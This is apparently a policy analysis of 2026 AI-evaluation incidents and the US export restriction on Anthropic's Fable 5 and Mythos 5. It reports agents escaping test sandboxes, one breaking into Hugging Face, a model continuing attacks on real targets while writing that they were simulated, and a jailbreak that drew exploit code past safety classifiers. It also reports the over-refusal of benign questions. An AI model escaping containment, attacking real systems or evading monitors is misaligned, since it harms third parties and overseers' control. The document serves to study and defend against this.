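The main risk of harm from the GAO's tests came from publishing the results. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the research at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). The GAO published its findings without the prompts, which lowers the risk but also keeps outsiders from repeating the tests.

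Tests of agents can do harm while they are running. In the 2026 incidents, agents reached the internet in three different ways. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In four cases that Anthropic investigated, an outside partner had built the tests and told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

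A ban on internet access would have prevented only UK AISI's incident, since the other test environments were already supposed to be closed. Evaluators also need to check that the block works, for instance by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each run. And because an agent may find a hole nobody knew about, they need to watch the run and be able to stop it.

UK AISI's staff ended all of its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, because UK AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. Monitoring of an evaluation has to cover an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. A monitor that checked only the reasoning might have missed the behaviour, because Mythos 5 had written that its targets were simulated.

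Instructions are not enough either. The experiments with Mythos 5 showed that a model can go on attacking after receiving clear information that its target is real, and clearer instructions did not fully stop GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. In its October account of the incident, UK AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, warns evaluators against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It advises them to limit an agent's permissions, give it credentials that expire quickly and practise emergency shutdowns.

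After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. The institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. These changes therefore took about two months, about twice the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for early access.

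Tighter containment also makes a capability test less realistic. An agent that can't download a common hacking tool may fail a task that a criminal with the same model would finish, so the test would underestimate the danger. Evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying the tools in advance, or by allowing downloads from a short list of sites and blocking everything the agent tries to send out.

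## How a test finding can become an export restriction

The US Commerce Department restricted the two Anthropic models in June 2026 by sending the company a letter. Export-control law lets officials do this without issuing a public rule, and no published standard ties their decision to a test result. It is also unsettled whether a person abroad who types a question into a model hosted in the United States receives an export.

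### Licences, controlled items and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of dual-use items. It has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Secretary carries out the Act on the president's behalf, and BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the detailed rules.

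Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Some licence requirements also apply to items not on the list, and Commerce relied on one such requirement for Anthropic's models.

An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology. The U.S. Code (2021) defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A machine tool is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and the instructions for building it are technology. An AI model is hard to place in this scheme. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that Commerce never identified an item for which Anthropic's models were "necessary".

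Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows controlled manufacturing instructions to an engineer from India whom it employs on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a licence. US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees, are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

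The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. This exclusion is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), the section of the regulations that defines "export". The Texas company could therefore give the engineer a working copy of a controlled program without making a deemed export, but sharing the program's source code would be one.

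### The published rule and the private letter

The commentator binarybreakaway writes in *What Hath Anthropic Wrought?* that controls on a new technology usually develop in four steps: a technical evaluation, a review by other departments, alignment with allies, and a public rule.

Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to lead an ongoing process, with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The process must consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would work, and it must include a public comment period. The State Department then proposes that the relevant international export-control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, add the technology to their control lists.

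The United States can still impose a control without allied agreement. If an international group has not listed the technology within three years, the responsible American agency can decide whether national security justifies keeping the control. When BIS publishes a rule, every company can check whether the rule covers its product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) (*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*) lets BIS notify a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specified exports of "any item subject to the EAR". BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain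 countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. If the company applies for a licence, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited this provision and section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used its power over emerging technology before.

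Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national anywhere in the world.

| | Published rule on an emerging technology | Letter to one company |
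|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every exporter of the item | The company that gets the letter |
| Technical assessment | Must draw on several kinds of public and classified information | No prescribed source |
| Other departments | Take part in identifying the technology | No formal sign-off, according to BIS |
| Allies | State Department proposes a shared control | No step |
| Public comment | Required | None |
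| Where CAISI or the NSA could come in | Evidence for identifying the technology; advice on licences | Evidence of "unacceptable risk"; retests before BIS lifts the requirement |

Both grounds for the June letter have gaps. Section 744.22 defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use must support such an organisation by developing, operating or maintaining certain military items. A criminal gang that used a model to write ransomware would not qualify.

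Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict nationals of all countries, and notes that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant.

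One possible justification is that a Chinese agency could pose as a customer in France, and a developer that cannot check its users' nationality would not know. This would support restricting anonymous customers worldwide, but it is a much weaker reason to bar Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knows.

The Act's emerging-technology power allows interim controls on technology "identified" through an interagency process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). If the government never identified the models through that process, the Act's text does not seem to support Commerce's use of this power. The department could reply that an interim control is of little use if it has to wait for public comment.

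The main argument for letters is speed. A hosted model can have users all over the world on the day of its release, and interagency reviews are rarely quick, according to binarybreakaway, who has taken part in several. But the Act also says that the export-control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and a private letter to one company is timely but neither transparent nor predictable.

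Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such letters can start to act like a rule before anyone has decided what the rule should be. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on its list, so that all developers would know where the threshold is.

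### Where CAISI's and the NSA's findings could come in

No published rule appears to require BIS to consult CAISI or the NSA before it restricts a model, and none appears to set a capability level at which a model needs a licence. Under the Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and other agencies "as appropriate". The NSA could be consulted as part of the Defense Department, but neither section 4817 nor section 744.22 mentions the NSA or CAISI. Hoefer likewise concludes that the government can assess models but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

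The NSA's threshold for "covered frontier models" does not fill this gap, because passing it triggers no licence requirement.

If the government took the ordinary route, both testers could still contribute. The process for identifying emerging technologies must draw on public information, which would include CAISI's published evaluations, and classified information, which could include the NSA's results.

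CAISI's tests of Chinese models could be especially useful in export decisions. Under the Act's statement of policy, American controls are generally less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources. If the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro held, a control on a new American model might keep similar abilities from foreign users for only about eight months, until a comparable Chinese model came out. BIS would then have to decide whether that delay was worth the cost to American companies.

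Test findings could matter again after a licence requirement is in place. When the Commerce Secretary reviews an application to export an emerging technology, he must consider what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat the export poses. A new safeguard test could also support lifting a restriction. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the June restriction to BIS's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

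The process leading from a test to a letter is shorter and harder to see. Lutnick, whose department contains both CAISI and BIS, signed the letter himself. CAISI could send him a finding and he could sign a letter the same day, without any outside body having to check the test.

Kessler's testimony suggests that CAISI's work played some part. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessing models. S&P Global doesn't report him citing a particular test, so his answer shows which office was responsible for assessment but not what it found. Four House members had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the letter, and for the names of the bodies that prepared them (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*,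 2026).

Even a very good test would resolve only part of the legal question. A capability evaluation can show that a model writes working exploits, but Section 744.22 also requires a risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will benefit. Evidence of that risk has to come mostly from intelligence about who is trying to use the model. A safeguard evaluation helps connect the model's capability to that risk, because a hostile service gains much less from an account if the safeguards hold.

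Which findings can lead to a restriction also depends on what the government is trying to control. Hoefer describes two approaches. Officials can ask whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or they can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a serious flaw in a common web server, and two models already on sale find the same flaw. Under the first approach, officials would probably not restrict the model, but they would need comparison tests to reach that conclusion. Under the second, they could restrict it after a single successful test.

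Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for restricting only new abilities, and another for restricting abilities whether or not other models have them. Controlling an ability that everyone already has imposes burdens for little benefit, but a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late, since nobody can take it back once it has spread. He expects officials to drift towards restricting abilities regardless of whether they are new, because this requires less knowledge of what other models can do. The Act's policy on foreign availability supports taking alternatives into account, but only those from foreign sources. An equally capable American model would not count, even if restricting just one of the two would achieve almost nothing.

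Export control also affects whether developers agree to testing. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. A developer hearing this might reasonably think that refusing a test had become riskier.

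### What a foreign user gets from a hosted model

Suppose an engineer in Brazil asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back text, but she never receives a copy of the model. Lawyers disagree about what, if anything, has been exported.

| What the export might be | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at the weights, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
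| Technology contained in the answer | Foreign users whose answers include controlled information | Most answers contain none |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated cloud access as a service outside its rules |
| Nothing | Nobody | Some answers might still contain controlled information |

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that the weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law. A person who has them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards. But a control on weights would not affect the Brazilian engineer's access. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers the developer needed to fix the problem.

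The best argument for export controls concerns a model's outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law applies to information based on its content, whether a person or a model produced it. If a model writes out a controlled design for someone abroad, the design has been exported, just as if an employee had emailed it. The developer decides who gets an account and which safeguards to use, so the developer would be the exporter. A jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent.

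The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for military items. The institute did not build anything to check that the information was correct. The result concerns military data, so it only indirectly supports controls on cyber tools under BIS's rules.

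Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, and this exclusion covers much of what models write. Just Security argues that it does not cover everything, because a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication.

If answers can be exports, jailbreak findings become legally important. As long as a model's classifiers reliably block exploit code, foreign customers get only harmless answers and there is little to control. Once testers get past the classifiers, the developer can no longer be sure which answers will leave the country. Commerce can then argue that only a ban on all foreign access would prevent harmful exports. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a preventive justification of this kind, so the legal dispute depends partly on how well the safeguards work.

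Commerce did not make that argument in its letter, however. Harvard Law Review notes that the department named the models themselves as what it was restricting and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help build. An answer the model has not yet written also fits the rules poorly, since BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release of it.

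The argument against control depends on that idea of release. Under the definition JD Supra reproduces, a foreign person must inspect something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or must receive technology or source code in an oral or written exchange. The engineer in Brazil sees neither the weights nor the source code. On this view, she has bought a service, and nothing has been exported unless the answer itself contains controlled technology.

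BIS took much the same position on cloud computing for years, in three advisory opinions that companies have relied on widely:

- In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR.
- In January 2011 it added that a foreign national who maintains cloud servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' content. Access to other controlled software or technology could still need a licence, as Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes.
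- In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered online stores whose customers run a program in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014) summarises the result: letting people use controlled software only in the cloud does not export that software to them.

All three opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The 2014 opinion is the closest match, because a Fable 5 customer also uses a program on someone else's server. The comparison is limited because an online accounting program mostly gives customers back their own figures in a new form, while an AI model can give them information they never had. The opinions are therefore strong evidence that access alone is not an export, but they do not settle whether a particular answer can be one.

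The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates that Commerce will reply that access can amount to release because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing the weights. The essay responds by comparing this to object code, which engineers can also reverse-engineer but which the deemed-export rule excludes. This is a good answer for foreign nationals inside the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports.

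Another argument is that the law protects the model's answers as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, the EAR has no such exemption. Section 4817(b)(4), however, bars the Commerce Secretary from using the emerging-technology power on anything covered by the provision that contains the sanctions exemption. If a court accepted that Fable 5's answers were informational materials, Commerce could lose the emerging-technology ground for its letter, though not necessarily the military-intelligence one.

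Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made the argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The company also claimed that the restriction went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Rozenshtein calls the authority for the June restriction plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The sources support a control on specific dangerous answers more strongly than one on access itself. But the narrower control would be very hard to run, because the developer would have to recognise controlled information in real time and know each user's nationality.

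### The remote-access bill and the 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since only one chamber had passed the bill and legislators sometimes act simply to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to control and what test result should trigger a restriction.

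The United States has had one published control on AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list as category 4E091. The rule did not cover use of a hosted model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that it also left out open-weight models because nobody can contain a file once it is published.

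In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Accounts differ on whether it did. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein write that the administration rescinded the rule. At the end of June 2026, Mayer Brown described a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie wrote that BIS was not currently enforcing the category. Because an announcement does not by itself remove a regulation, the rule was probably still formally in place that June but had no practical effect. BIS therefore had no working public rule on AI models to apply when officials became worried about Fable 5, and a letter was the quickest tool it had.

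## The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and other releases that year

The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Most of the case took place in phone calls, meetings and private letters, so many details come only from unnamed sources in news reports.

| Date | What happened | Source of the information |
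|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Anthropic's published announcement |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak | Unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June, daytime | Officials press Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models | Unnamed people on both sides |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce requires licences for both models | Letter that reporters saw; Anthropic's published statement |
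| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic shuts off both models for all users | Anthropic's published statement; press reports for the time |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce, without relief | Company spokesperson; unnamed official |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 | Letter that reporters saw |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | Letter that Reuters saw; Lutnick's public post |
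| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic's published announcement |

### Amazon's warning and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least 13 billion dollars in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch and found a way round the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

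This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. A single source told Reuters much the same (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, carried by The Straits Times). The other companies may not have had findings of their own, since Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

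On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. At Trump's direction, Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned him that a letter was coming, according to an unnamed US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it.

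Two news agencies obtained copies of Lutnick's letter. Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, quotes the main requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

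Reuters and Bloomberg seem to disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a legal category of risk without describing any evidence for it. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

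By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone. It could in theory have blocked only foreign nationals, but the requirement took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even some supporters of export controls on AI were puzzled. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at a University of California institute, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

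The government may have wanted a complete shutdown from the start. The unnamed official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, Commerce used a rule about foreign nationals to withdraw the models from Americans as well.

### What Amazon's researchers found

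Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, with whom Anthropic shared the report. The researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

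Anthropic's description became more complete over the 18 days. On 12 June it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code only in its 30 June account, a significant addition because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development.

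Anthropic still considers the finding a minor jailbreak, because much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Judging by the company's own evidence, the safeguards let through a kind of output they should have blocked, but this example was probably of little use to an attacker.

Officials described the finding in more alarming terms. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* quotes an administration official as saying, on the day of the letter, that another company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos". Anthropic mentioned only Fable 5. The two products share an underlying model, so anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique did not come close to a complete bypass.

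### Where the accounts conflict

The administration and Anthropic have given different accounts of the hours before the letter, the approval of the launch and the role of China.

| Question | Case against Anthropic | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did it have time to respond? | Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get it to pull the model (unnamed official) | The government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and did not describe the threat (unnamed source) |
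| Did it refuse to act? | Amodei said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (David Sacks) | It did not refuse to resolve the issue (unnamed source) |
| Should it have waited to launch? | It failed to "honor" the June executive order (unnamed officials) | The government explicitly approved the launch (Anthropic) |
| Did Chinese access play a part? | Partly, because officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (one unnamed person) | Officials did not raise this when discussing the jailbreak (company spokesperson) |

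The accounts of the timing are partly compatible, since officials could have spent the morning asking Anthropic to pull the model and then set a deadline at 1 p.m. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the warning there was no sign that the government saw the export of Fable 5 as a national security threat. That is consistent with hours of earlier calls only if the officials on those calls did not describe the problem as a national security threat.

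Anthropic's claim that it got no details is better supported than the rest of its account, at least for the letter, because Bloomberg also found no explanation in it. Unnamed sources close to the company reported the 90-minute deadline. If the report is accurate, Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the models, since a new safeguard would have taken much longer to build. The deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived.

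Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, is the only named person who accuses Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the public post in which he did so. A source familiar with the administration's thinking similarly told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic's position "at the outset" was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. The company's statement that night also played down the jailbreak, so it very probably did tell officials that the finding was not serious. It is much less certain that Anthropic refused to change anything, because people may have taken its argument that the finding was not serious as a refusal.

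Officials' complaint about the executive order is hard to reconcile with its text. Trump had signed the order a week before the launch, and agencies had until 1 August to set up the voluntary review. Anthropic therefore had no finished process to wait for, and the order did not require it to use one. Officials may have meant that Anthropic should have held the model back in the spirit of the order. A full 30-day access window starting on the day of signing would have ended on 2 July, one day after Fable 5 became available again.

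Anthropic's claim that the government approved the launch is also uncertain. The company told Axios that it had "explicit approval", and a person close to it told Reuters the same. But two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that the government did not object, which is not necessarily approval. Neither side has published a document that would settle the question.

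The claim about a China-linked group first came from one person "familiar with the matter", whom Albergotti did not identify as an official. It was unclear which organisation had used Mythos or how it had got access. Two days later the White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic cut off its access without any threat of export controls.

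Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. They add that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom firm that the administration suspected of having links to China. Other accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for considering it linked to China.

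Albergotti's source was probably describing the same dispute. In that case, the "China-linked group" was a partner that Anthropic had chosen but officials distrusted, and the claim isn't evidence that Chinese hackers broke in. The dispute predates Mythos 5, so it concerned an earlier version of the model. The dispute may well have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances in June, but a single source is weak evidence that it was a reason for the restriction.

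### The reasons each side gave

Officials explained the restriction largely as a matter of trust. One told Axios "They screwed us" and argued that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another said the government's "hands were tied". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

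One official also told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because none surpassed Mythos in capability. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own national security systems were ready. Executive Order 14409 contains no such requirement.

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company said its combination of strong safeguards and monitoring made Fable 5 about as risky as models already on the market. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,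 but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

The two sides were judging different risks. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, and an answer that a weaker model also gives is no more dangerous coming from Fable 5. Officials were more worried about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed completely, and by that measure a flaw in its safeguards is worse than the same flaw in a weaker model's. It is unclear whether someone could have extended Amazon's technique to the complex exploits that only a model of Mythos 5's class can write. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The government told Axios that it ran its own tests, but it has not published them.

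The jailbreak can't fully explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted its cyber safeguards for vetted partners, so they didn't need a jailbreak to use it for cyber work. Commerce may have included Mythos 5 because the two products share a model. The worry about diversion in Lutnick's letter and the earlier dispute over Glasswing partners would also explain the restriction.

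Sacks and a White House official both said that the June restriction had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Outsiders can't check these denials, though the official also told Axios that Anthropic's poor communication had made both disputes worse.

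### The letters of 26 and 30 June

On Monday 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, but the controls stayed in place. Herrera and Nolan understood the talks to have ended in an impasse by the next day. They also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough instead, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anthropic therefore seems to have had no clear technical target at that stage.

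Daily talks led to a partial settlement on 26 June, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Several outlets then obtained Lutnick's letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. In it, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

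As Reddie quotes it, the letter removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The listed organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to The State of AI.

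Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter, so Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who would use the models. The government could approve each organisation that received Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its release depended on its safeguards.

He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not explain what this meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

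The letter of 30 June was a little more specific. Reuters saw it, and DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Lutnick wrote in a public post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

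The same day, Anthropic published its own commitments to give designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Although Anthropic describes the industry standard it wants to develop with the government as "voluntary", its own cooperation was no longer voluntary in the usual sense, because Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke its promises to him. The executive order could not have put the company in this position because it has no penalty for refusing.

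The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the legal restriction ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to foreign partners, but on 30 June it had restored access only to a set of US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government about the rest. Axios reported on 3 July that it was still unclear when allied countries would get Anthropic's models. Chatham House calls the administration's handling of the case volatile and points out that the original ban had cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

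### The new classifier and CAISI's re-test

Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier while working with the government, and used it to close the gap that Amazon had found. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and, as before, passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

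The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to variations on it, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure is based on. Even if every attempt had been blocked, the company would have needed about 300 attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was above 99 per cent. Some attempts got through, so it would have needed more.

The improved classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Fable 5 was already unusually cautious before the change. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking it "What is protein?" the day after its launch switched the user to the weaker model. Anthropic quickly fixed that example and said it would also reduce the new false alarms.

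The classifier may have done little to limit what an attacker could learn, because Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. The classifier would be more useful if Amazon's technique could have led to something only Fable 5 could do, which was the officials' worry.

Amazon was satisfied with the result. Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic on the protections. She concluded that Fable 5 now offered much stronger reasoning in most subjects without giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities". Her assessment is useful support because Amazon had raised the alarm, but the company was also about to resume selling Fable 5.

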